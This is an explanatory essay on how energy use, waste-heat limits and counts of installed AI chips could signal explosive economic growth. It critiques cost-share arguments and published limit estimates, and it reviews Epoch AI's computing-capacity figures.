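Many economists have used Granger-causality tests to study the relationship between energy use and GDP. One variable Granger-causes a second if past values of the first improve forecasts of the second beyond what the second's own past values provide. Researchers test both whether energy use Granger-causes GDP and whether GDP Granger-causes energy use.

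Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *New Perspectives on Growth and Sustainability*, describe the results as inconclusive and dependent on the economy and region studied. Csereklyei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bruns and others that found few robust results in this literature. The exception was that income Granger-causes energy use once researchers control for energy prices.

That exception favours the view that energy follows growth, but the test only shows whether one quantity helps to predict the other. If a power company builds a plant because it expects a boom, energy supply rises before output without having caused the boom. Energy can still serve as an indicator despite this ambiguity, as long as it and output keep moving together, whichever one leads.

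The mainstream case for a minor role rests on energy's share of costs. In a competitive market, firms buy an input until the last dollar they spend on it yields a dollar of output. A 1% change in the input should then change output by 1% multiplied by the input's share of costs. Suppose energy's share is 5% and stays there. If every other input, allowing for better technology, grows 30% a year and energy only 2%, output grows at

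1.30^0.95 × 1.02^0.05 − 1 = 28%

On this reasoning growth could be close to explosive with energy use almost flat, and energy would be a useless indicator.

The weak point is the assumption that energy's share of costs stays at 5%. That requires firms to keep replacing energy with other inputs, however little energy they have left. When an input is hard to replace, scarcity raises both its price and its share of costs. This happened in the United States in the 1970s, when energy's cost share rose temporarily despite a long-run decline of about 1% a year.

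Data centres show the limits of the cost-share rule. *Power Hungry*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, found that electricity rose from 0.8% to 1.6% of total costs at large integrated AI companies between 2019 and 2023, and was 13–15% at companies that only run data centres. Under the rule, a share of 1.6% implies that halving an AI company's electricity would cut its output by about 1%. In practice, a large part of its chips would stop running. The rule is reliable for small changes around current conditions, but a 30% growth rate would soon move the economy far from them.

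In a series of papers in the 2000s, Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr argued that economists should measure useful work as an input to production instead of raw energy, much of which is wasted. Useful work is the heat, motion and light that machines deliver, calculated as energy multiplied by the efficiency of converting it. When they added useful work to a growth model alongside capital and labor, the model reproduced American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s with hardly any unexplained technical progress.

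The fit is striking, but useful work includes conversion efficiency, which is itself a form of technical progress, so the model has moved some of the unexplained growth into one of its inputs. Two series that both rise steadily for decades will also fit each other fairly well regardless of how they are related.

Their distinction still helps in judging how far intensity could fall. According to the Energy Institute, only about a third of the world's energy supply ends up as useful energy. Without any losses, the world could get the same useful energy from about a third of the supply. If intensity fell by 21.5% a year, it would reach that limit in four and a half years. Further falls would have to come from needing less useful energy, through better insulation or lighter vehicles, or from producing different things.

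Efficiency gains also tend to save less energy than engineers calculate, because they make energy services cheaper and people then use more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. If a new lamp needs half the electricity for the same light, and people respond by using 30% more light, electricity use falls by 35% rather than 50%, and the rebound is 30% of the expected saving. If they more than doubled their use of light, electricity use would rise.

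Computing may be an example of this rebound. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all reported better energy efficiency in their 2026 sustainability reports, yet Google's electricity consumption rose more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth*. That is about 24% a year. The figures don't show how much of this growth was rebound and how much would have happened anyway, but they are a reason not to assume that efficient chips will keep the energy use of an AI boom low.

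These arguments do not settle which way causation runs, but they make a sustained fall in energy intensity of more than 20% a year look unlikely without a shift towards products that need very little energy.

### Choices that change the reading

Statisticians can count energy at several stages. Primary energy is what people take from nature, such as coal going into a power plant. Final energy is what reaches the customer, such as electricity at the socket, and useful energy is what remains after losses in the lamp or motor. A coal plant turns about three units of primary energy into one unit of electricity, and a gas plant about two into one.

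Solar panels and wind turbines burn no fuel, so statisticians have to choose how to count their primary energy. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, compare two conventions. The substitution method counts the fossil fuel that would have produced the same electricity, so 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of solar power become about 250 TWh of primary energy. The physical energy content method counts them as 100 TWh. For 100 TWh of nuclear power, the substitution method gives about 250 TWh and the physical energy content method gives 300 TWh. The Energy Institute switched to physical energy content in 2025.

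Under the new method, replacing a coal plant with solar panels cuts primary energy by two-thirds even though customers receive the same electricity. This accounting effect explains some of the recent fall in energy intensity. Solar generation rose by 600 TWh in 2025, which is 2.2 EJ by physical content and about 5.4 EJ by substitution. The difference is roughly half a percent of world energy supply, which is large relative to total growth of 1.3%. Explosive growth powered by solar panels would therefore show a smaller rise in primary energy than the same growth powered by coal. The effect is limited in size, but figures from before and after 2025 are comparable only if they use the same method.

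Electricity is less sensitive to this choice, and computers and most robots run on it. Its weakness as an indicator is that it also rises when people switch from other fuels. When a driver replaces a petrol car with an electric one, electricity use rises and total energy use falls, though the driver travels no further. Electricity has grown faster than total energy supply in all but two years of this century. Because it is only about 19% of that supply, it could jump while the total changes much less.

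Weather adds noise to both. Heat waves helped push world electricity growth to 4.4% in 2024. India's electricity use had grown by more than 6% in each of the four years before 2025, then rose only 1.4% in 2025 because an early, strong monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and water pumps. A change of a percentage point or two in a single year is therefore weak evidence of a change in economic growth.

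National energy figures can also mislead when goods and services are produced in one country and used in another. Territorial accounts count the energy used inside a country's borders, while consumption-based accounts assign it to the country that buys the finished product. If a country closes a steelworks and imports the same steel, its territorial energy use falls and the exporter's rises, but world energy use stays the same. The IEA thinks a shift towards exports and heavy industry was one reason China's energy intensity hardly improved between 2019 and 2024. Similarly, an American data centre that serves users in Europe adds to America's territorial energy use. World totals avoid this problem, so they are a safer guide to changes in global output.

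Energy statistics include a robot's electricity but not a worker's food, so automation also brings the energy used for some work into the statistics. Contucci and colleagues estimate food energy at 2.9 kilowatt-hours per person per day. That is about 31 EJ a year worldwide, or 5% of energy supply, so the distortion is modest.

### The latest figures

World energy use gives no sign of explosive growth. The table combines the IEA's figures for 2025 with those of the Energy Institute.

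| Measure | Growth in 2025 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World energy, IEA | 1.3% | 2% in 2024; just below the previous decade's average |
| World energy, Energy Institute | 1.7% | Total passed 600 EJ for the first time |
| World electricity, IEA | about 3% | 4.4% in 2024; 2.8% a year in 2014–2024 |
| US energy, IEA | 2.1% | Second-fastest since 2000, leaving out recoveries from recessions |
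| US electricity, IEA | 2% | 2.8% in 2024; over three times the previous decade's average |
| World data centres, IEA | about 17% | 70 TWh of an 800 TWh rise in electricity use |

The two figures for world energy differ partly because the organisations process their data differently. For example, the Energy Institute adjusts its growth rates for leap years, which adds nearly 0.3 percentage points in 2025 because 2024 had an extra day. The difference doesn't matter here. World GDP grew 3.1% in 2025, according to the IEA. If growth had really been 30%, energy intensity would have had to fall 22% in one year, and the record fall is 3.3%.

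The United States has departed slightly from its recent trend. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in its electricity use. A cold winter also raised demand, and expensive gas led power companies to burn more coal, which uses more primary energy to generate the same amount of electricity. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use will grow by close to 2% a year from 2026 to 2030, which is more than twice the rate of the past decade but far below explosive growth.

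Data centres' electricity use is growing fast, but estimates of the total vary widely. The IEA's increase of 70 TWh at 17% growth implies total use of about 480 TWh in 2025. The Energy Institute puts the total at 788 TWh, and Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* reports that this series rose by 130 TWh, or about 20%. The two organisations presumably define data centres differently. Their growth rates are much closer than their totals, and growth matters more for spotting a change of pace. At 17–20% a year, data centres' electricity use doubles about every four years.

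American data centres used nearly 313 TWh of the Energy Institute's total, according to McCarthy (2026) at the news site Canary Media. That equals 7% of American electricity generation, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The worldwide share is only 2–3%, so 20% growth in data centres' electricity use adds half a percentage point to the growth of world electricity use. Growth of 27% in a year would add about 7,800 TWh to world electricity use, ten times what all data centres used in 2025.

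Only forecasts are available for 2026. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026) forecasts that world electricity use will grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. Both rates are above the recent average but below the 2024 rate. The 2026 figures will be harder to interpret because the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and some governments have introduced emergency measures to save energy. As in 1980, energy intensity could fall unusually fast because fuel is scarce, even without an economic boom.

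Annual energy statistics also come out no sooner than GDP figures. The IEA published its 2025 review in April 2026, and the Energy Institute followed in June. Electricity data can come out much sooner, which is one reason analysts use them to check official figures for Chinese growth.

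## Calculating how much energy use the planet can bear

Energy use on Earth could not grow by 30% a year for long, because all the energy people use eventually turns into heat. The planet can get rid of extra heat only by warming up and radiating more of it into space. Several researchers have used this to estimate how much energy a civilisation could use before its planet became too hot. Such a limit also determines how many years energy use could remain an indicator of explosive growth.

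### Earth's energy budget

According to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that directly faces the sun. The average over the whole globe, day and night, is 340 watts per square metre (W/m²). Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of this, and Earth absorbs the rest, about 240 W/m². Over the planet's surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that adds up to about 122 petawatts (1 PW = 10¹⁵ watts).

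People use about 600 exajoules of energy a year. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives an average power of 0.019 PW, or 0.016% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Spread evenly over the globe, human energy use releases about 0.04 W/m² of heat. People have changed Earth's energy balance far more by adding greenhouse gases to the air. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, puts the net human effect since 1750 at 2.72 W/m², roughly 70 times as much. Waste heat matters more locally. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, from the American atmospheric research organisation UCAR, gives 0.39 W/m² for the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² for western Europe, when the world average was 0.028 W/m².

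### From added heat to warming

By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Assume that a fixed share of the radiation from Earth's surface escapes through the atmosphere. If the planet absorbs sunlight *S* at a surface temperature *T*, and people add heat *Q*, the outgoing radiation has to rise from *S* to *S* + *Q*. The temperature must then rise by

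Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *Q*/*S*)^(1/4) − 1]

which for small amounts of heat is close to (*T*/4) × (*Q*/*S*). Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin (15 °C). Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would therefore warm the planet by about 288 × 0.01 / 4 = 0.7 °C.

That calculation leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water. Without feedbacks, each degree of warming makes the planet radiate an extra 4 × 240 / 288 = 3.3 W/m². With them, Forster and colleagues estimate that the figure is only about 1.16 W/m². Releasing heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 W/m², would therefore eventually warm the planet by 2.4 / 1.16, or about 2 °C. This treats a watt released at the surface like a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, which is good enough for a rough estimate. The 1.16 W/m² figure is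 unreliable for warming of 10 °C or more, because feedbacks are expected to strengthen as the planet warms.

Climate models suggest that the simple formula gives roughly the right amount of warming, though somewhat too little. Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, added waste heat to such a model. With 1.2 W/m² of waste heat over the United States and western Europe, the model produced 0.44–0.54 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, applied the formula to the same case and got 0.36 °C.

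### How soon the heat would matter

One per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1.2 PW, or 64 times today's energy use. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach that level in ln 64 / ln 1.3 = 16 years. At 2.3% a year, close to the average growth rate of the past 75 years, it would take about 180 years.

| Heat from energy use | Multiple of today's energy use | Warming without feedbacks | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2.3% growth |
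| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 64 | 0.7 °C | 16 | 183 |
| 10% of absorbed sunlight | 640 | 7 °C | 25 | 284 |
| 100% of absorbed sunlight | 6,400 | 54 °C | 33 | 386 |

Energy use grows tenfold in just under nine years at 30% annual growth and in about a century at 2.3%. The date when it reaches a planetary limit therefore depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact limit, and when growth is fast, uncertainty in the climate science changes that date very little. If feedbacks triple the warming from a given amount of heat, the planet reaches any chosen limit only about four years sooner at 30% growth, but 48 years sooner at 2.3%.

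These are the dates when people would be releasing the heat. The full warming would come later, because the oceans absorb most of the extra energy and warm slowly.

### Which energy sources add heat

Fossil fuels and nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground or in atoms, so all of it is new heat. A coal plant adds about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Fusion would also add heat, however clean and plentiful it was. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost no heat, because the energy they take from air and water came from sunlight and would have become heat anyway.

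A solar panel on the ground also uses sunlight that was already arriving. It adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers and so absorbs light that the ground would have reflected. Per unit of electricity, the extra heat is

(reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel) / efficiency of the panel

If the ground reflects 20% of sunlight and a solar panel reflects 10% and is 20% efficient, each unit of electricity adds half a unit of heat, a sixth as much as electricity from coal. Over dark ground the figure could be zero. Over a bright desert that reflects 35%, it would be 1.25 units, which is still less than for coal. Balbi and Lingam get 0.3 units for an ideal case in which perfectly black panels convert all the light they receive, on a planet that reflects 30%.

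Space-based solar power loses this advantage. Collectors in orbit would catch sunlight that would otherwise miss Earth, so the energy they beamed down would add heat to the planet, as nuclear power does. A data centre in orbit, however, could radiate its heat directly into space and send down only data.

### Four estimates of the limit

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that Earth could not warm by more than about 1 °C without severe changes to sea level, cloud and rainfall. One degree is about 0.3% of Earth's absolute temperature, and radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so he allowed people to add heat equal to 1.2% of the sun's input, or 2.1 PW. He forgot to subtract reflected sunlight, which would have lowered the limit to about 1.5 PW. Starting from 1972 and assuming the 7% annual growth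 then typical of Western energy consumption, he expected the world to reach 2.1 PW in 2054.

The omission moves von Hoerner's date by only five years, but his growth rate was far too high. World energy use has roughly tripled since 1972, whereas at the 7% a year he assumed, it would have grown about 40-fold. He had taken the growth rate of rich countries during an unusually strong period and applied it to the whole world for most of a century.

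Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, repeated the exercise with newer data. They set the limit at 12 °C of warming, a rough estimate of the heat stress that people and other mammals could survive, and calculated that 22 PW of non-solar energy use would cause it. The world would reach that level in 2290 if energy use grew at 2.6% a year, the average since 1850, or in 2370 at 2%, the average for 1975–2015. With ideal solar panels the dates move to 2330 and 2430, but the panels would cover about 40% of the planet. They also plotted a path on which energy use levels off at 2,000 exajoules a year, about three times today's level, and never comes near the limit. Because the limit is on power, any date for reaching it depends on an assumed growth rate.

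Balbi and Lingam use two limits on warming. The first is 6 °C, which might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological models they cite. The second is about 42 °C, at which a planet could start to lose its water to space. They find that growth in energy use of around 1% a year would bring dangerous warming within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth around 1800. Starting from today's higher energy use, their formula gives about 630 years to the first limit and 850 to the second at 1% growth, or 24 and 32 years at 30% growth.

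*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) gives by far the most alarming date. Robert Nachtrieb of MIT's business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin calculate when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the "Kelvin Limit". At 15% growth, the recent rate for data centres' electricity use, it would take 67 years.

The main problem is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply this 15% to all the world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, from the start. Data centres used only about 1.7 exajoules in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's figures. If only data centres' use grew 15% a year, it would take 39 years longer to reach the same limit and would have to grow eight-million-fold. Nachtrieb and Smith give AI and other energy uses separate growth rates in a simulation, but not in the calculation behind the 67 years. They also list reasons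 why AI's growth might slow, including the price of electricity. Von Hoerner's 7% was at least a rate for whole economies, but it still failed within decades.

Using the boiling point as the limit, by contrast, makes the estimate too long. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that people could not live on Earth long before its surface reached 100 °C. With Mullan and Haqq-Misra's limit of 12 °C, the 67 years would shrink to 47. A smaller error is that the 67-year result requires a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin, Earth's temperature as seen from space, but uses the surface temperature as the endpoint. Starting from the surface's 288 kelvin roughly halves the heat needed and shortens the time by about five years.

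If only data centres' energy use grows, total energy use would reach the 12 °C limit in about 86 years. This assumes that a growth rate observed for five years continues throughout, so the figure is better read as a demonstration of compound growth than as a forecast.

| Estimate | Limit | Assumed growth in energy use | When energy use reaches the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Hoerner | 1 °C of warming | 7% | 2054 |
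| Mullan and Haqq-Misra, non-solar | 12 °C of warming | 2.6% or 2% | 2290 or 2370 |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra, solar | 12 °C of warming | 2.6% or 2% | 2330 or 2430 |
| Balbi and Lingam | 6 °C or 42 °C of warming | 1% | Within about 1,000 years of 1800 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | Surface at 100 °C | 15% | In 67 years |

None of these limits is completely fixed. People could reflect more sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Raising the share that Earth reflects from 29% to 29.7% would offset the heat from 1.2 PW of energy use. But after another eight or nine years of 30% growth, offsetting the heat would take ten times as much extra reflection, so this would delay the problem only briefly.

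### The Kardashev scale

Writers on very long-run growth often describe energy use with a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. He wanted to estimate how powerful a radio signal another civilisation could send. He described a Type I civilisation as close to the level "presently attained on the earth" (quoted in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, 2026). A Type II civilisation harnesses the energy of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Later writers mostly redefined Type I as using all the energy available on a planet, so humanity no longer qualifies.

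The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

where *P* is power in watts. Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts (10 PW), Type II is 10²⁶ and Type III is 10³⁶. Today's 1.9 × 10¹³ watts gives *K* = (13.28 − 6) / 10 = 0.73. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations, arrives at 0.67. The difference disappears if *K* = 2 stands for the sun's actual output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts instead of Sagan's round number.

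Each increase of 0.1 in *K* represents a tenfold increase in energy use, so *K* is a poor measure of changes in the pace of growth. It rose only from 0.68 to 0.73 between 1972 and 2025, and even growth of 30% a year would raise it by only 0.011 a year. Where energy figures are available, their growth rate is a better measure.

Energy use would reach *K* = 1 on the Kardashev scale after about 24 years of 30% growth. If none of that energy were solar, the planet would warm by nearly 6 °C before feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam estimate that an Earth-like planet could sustain at most *K* = 0.85–0.9, but by their warming formula, *K* = 0.9, or 1 PW, would warm Earth by only 0.6 °C. They appear to have entered a difference in sunlight as a fraction of what Earth receives instead of in watts per square metre, as their equation requires. With the correct units, their two temperature limits correspond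 to *K* = 1.0 and *K* = 1.09.

Critics mostly object that the scale ignores what a civilisation gets for its energy. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that the scale gives the same rating to a civilisation that wastes its power and one that uses it for sophisticated computation. *Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes efficiency in using energy from efficiency in acquiring it, meaning how much equipment, material and upkeep new supply requires. A country that switched to solar panels and electric cars could therefore fall on the scale while its people lived better. The scale also doesn't distinguish between energy used for hospitals and energy used for war, or show who benefits.

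Several alternatives to *K* try to measure ability more directly. The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, and John Smart proposed measures of efficiency and density. Sharma's "cognitive" version multiplies power by the fraction devoted to computing and by the operations that hardware performs per joule. It would rise if an AI boom diverted electricity from other uses, whereas *K* would not change. But it covers only computing, and two of its three factors are harder to measure than energy. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) calls Kardashev's levels crude but sees no obvious better replacement. That is reasonable for ranking imaginary civilisations, but judging a real economy doesn't require a single number.

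### How long energy use could signal explosive growth

The heat limit is too far above current energy use to rule out explosive growth in the near future. Energy use could grow 30% a year for over a decade before its heat matched the warming effect of today's greenhouse gases. Global temperature would therefore be a very poor early indicator. After five years of 30% growth, energy use would be 3.7 times as high, which would be obvious in energy statistics, but the extra heat would eventually warm the planet by only about 0.1 °C, even with feedbacks.

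If output grew 30% a year, energy use would probably grow only 11% to 27% a year because energy intensity would fall. At 27%, non-solar energy use would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in 17 years and the 6 °C limit in 26. At 11%, it would reach them in 40 and 60 years. Energy use on Earth could therefore serve as an indicator of explosive growth for between two and six decades, or somewhat longer if most of the energy came from solar panels on the ground.

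After that, flat energy use on Earth would no longer show that economic growth had stopped. Output could still grow through better efficiency or a shift to products that need little energy. Industry could also move into space, where its energy use might be missing from national statistics, so an observer would also have to count energy use beyond Earth. Even in space, energy use growing 30% a year would reach the sun's entire output about 117 years from now.

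## Counting installed computing capacity

Data centres use only 2–3% of the world's electricity, so even very fast growth in AI barely changes total energy use. Counting AI chips gives a clearer view of the AI sector. No public register lists these chips, so analysts estimate their number from chip companies' sales and data centres' power use.

### From company accounts to working chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of estimated sales from the main AI chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell, although Nvidia has disclosed a fair amount about its two most recent generations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* explains how researchers usually estimate these numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, they split reported revenue between products using the companies' comments to investors, then divide by an estimated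 average price. For Google's chips, known as TPUs, they estimate spending from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them, and divide that by a price.

Much of a chip count is spending divided by a price, as real GDP is, rather than a direct count of physical units. If a company earns $30 billion from a chip that analysts think sells for $30,000, they will estimate that it sold a million chips. If the true price was $36,000, it sold only about 833,000. A price error that stays the same percentage every year distorts the estimated total but not its growth rate.

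Chips differ greatly in speed, so the next step is to convert them to a common unit, the Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The formula in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip / peak speed of an H100)

where speed means operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that can't handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

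Converting chip counts into computing power matters even over short periods. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but the total computing power of its shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026).

This gives the capacity sold, which needs three corrections to give the capacity in use. Chips need a building, power and cooling before they can run. If the cumulative total sold triples every year and chips start work three months after their sale, the operating stock is 3^(−1/4) = 76% of that total. With a six-month delay, it is 58%. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, but if power shortages lengthened the delay, sales would grow faster than working capacity.

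Retirements matter much less for now. When cumulative sales triple every year, chips more than four years old make up only 3^(−4), or about 1%, of the total. If growth slowed to 30% a year, they would eventually make up 35%, and a count that didn't subtract retired chips could greatly overstate installed capacity.

The last correction is for utilisation, because chips sometimes stand idle and run below their peak speed when busy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model to 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak operations per second and 30% of their peak memory speed. Better utilisation can raise output without any new chips, but it can't exceed 100%, so a rise from 40% to 80% doubles output and leaves no room for a second doubling.

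### Checking the count against electric power

The other way to estimate a data centre's computing capacity is to divide its power by the power needed per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* applies this method to OpenAI, which has disclosed its power capacity in gigawatts (GW). The last column divides power by computing capacity.

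| End of year | OpenAI's power | Estimated H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1,100 |

OpenAI's power use grew about 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing capacity grew about 17-fold because newer chips perform more computation per watt. An estimate for 2025 based on the 2023 ratio of computing capacity to power use would have been below one million H100-equivalents.

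The same method can test the worldwide count. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total above 15 million H100-equivalents and the power draw of the chips alone at over 10 GW. With everything included, they would need about 17 GW at OpenAI's 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, or 24 GW at the 1,600 watts of a large Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that site at 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW. Both totals fit the "tens of gigawatts" in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but the test is weak because all these estimates come from one organisation and rely on many of the same chip specifications.

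Electricity statistics provide a more independent check. If the stock of chips tripled in both 2024 and 2025 to reach 15 million, it averaged roughly 3 million in the first year and 9 million in the second. Running the extra 6 million around the clock at 1,100–1,600 watts each would take 58–84 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres' electricity use rose by 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, while the Energy Institute estimates 130. Some of that growth had nothing to do with AI, and some chips were still in boxes or ran below full power, so the close match with the International Energy Agency's figure is only weak evidence that the chip count is accurate. But if the count were three times too high, the error would probably have shown up in the electricity data.

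Lists of individual data centres, often compiled with the help of satellite images, miss most of the world's AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. By March 2026, Epoch AI's list of large data centres covered 26% of the world total. Such lists show where capacity is and who controls it, but they are less suitable for measuring world growth, because they also grow when researchers find sites that already existed.

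### The latest totals

The figure of 15 million H100 equivalents dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of record-breaking sites, gives a newer total of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026. Extrapolating from that total, the stock would reach about 41 million at the end of December 2026 if it has continued to grow 2.6 times a year.

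About 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Any early effects on electricity use or construction should therefore be much easier to see in American figures than in world totals.

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), report that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. One is described as growth of a stock and the other as growth of the additions to it. An invented example shows how the two compare when sales surge and then slow:

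| Year | Added | Growth of additions | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 8 | 4× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 23 | 2.9× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 60.5 | 2.6× |
| 5, with flat sales | 37.5 | 1× | 98 | 1.6× |

After sales growth slows in year 3, the stock grows faster than additions for a while, because each year's additions are still large relative to the existing stock. Something similar happened in 2025, when the stock tripled and additions grew by a factor of 2.7, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In year 5 sales don't grow, yet the stock grows by 62%, twice the threshold for explosive growth. Additions are therefore better for spotting a change of pace.

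But the simpler explanation for most of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 is probably that the 3.3 covers a longer period. It also appears to describe additions, since a summary of Emberson's work, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, quotes the method as fitting a trend to quarterly sales. The longer period includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. One year of 6× growth followed by two of 2.5× averages 3.3× a year.

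Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown might also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### When the unit changes the answer

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but running an AI model also requires fetching data from memory. To generate text, a chip first processes the user's whole request at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to fetch the model's parameters and stored results for all the text so far, so its arithmetic units often spend much of this stage waiting for data.

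Epoch AI's model of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips shows the effect. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, for *B* users at once. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Before allowing for real-world losses, the time in milliseconds is approximately

time = the larger of 1.5*B* (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5*B* (moving data)

With 400 users, the arithmetic takes 600 milliseconds and moving the data takes 1,069. Chips with twice the arithmetic speed would count as twice as many H100-equivalents but would not finish any sooner. Doubling the memory speed would cut the time to 600 milliseconds and raise output by 78% without changing the number of H100-equivalents. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 users.

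*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index to deal with this problem. "Inference" means running a trained model. The index compares chips on memory and communication with other chips, as well as on operations per second. Communication matters because large models are spread over many chips that must constantly exchange results.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with the sales data. World capacity for agentic inference, in which AI systems work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. At these rates, agentic inference capacity doubles in five and a half months and 8-bit capacity in nearly nine. If both rates persisted for three years, agentic inference capacity would grow 5.5 times as much as 8-bit capacity.

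The higher figure may not be correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4 times a year, no faster than arithmetic capacity, for both short and long requests. This estimate did not treat communication between chips separately, which may explain some of the difference. The amount of inference capacity also depends heavily on the kind of work. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, running the same model, could produce 20 billion tokens a second for users who send short requests, but only 500 million for users who send 128,000 tokens at a time.

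Installed computing capacity is at least doubling each year by every measure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect whether growth exceeds 30% a year. The choice does matter a great deal when converting chips into an amount of work. The measures also leave out improvements in the models, which let the same chip do more useful work each year.

### Computing grew explosively long before AI

Growth this fast is fairly normal for computing, though it would be alarming in almost any other industry. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that performance had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, with most of the gain coming after a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War.

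Nordhaus studied the performance and cost of individual machines. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López instead estimated the world's total computing capacity in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) by multiplying the number of devices in use by their performance. They found general-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, when it reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. World GDP grew at roughly its usual pace over the same period.

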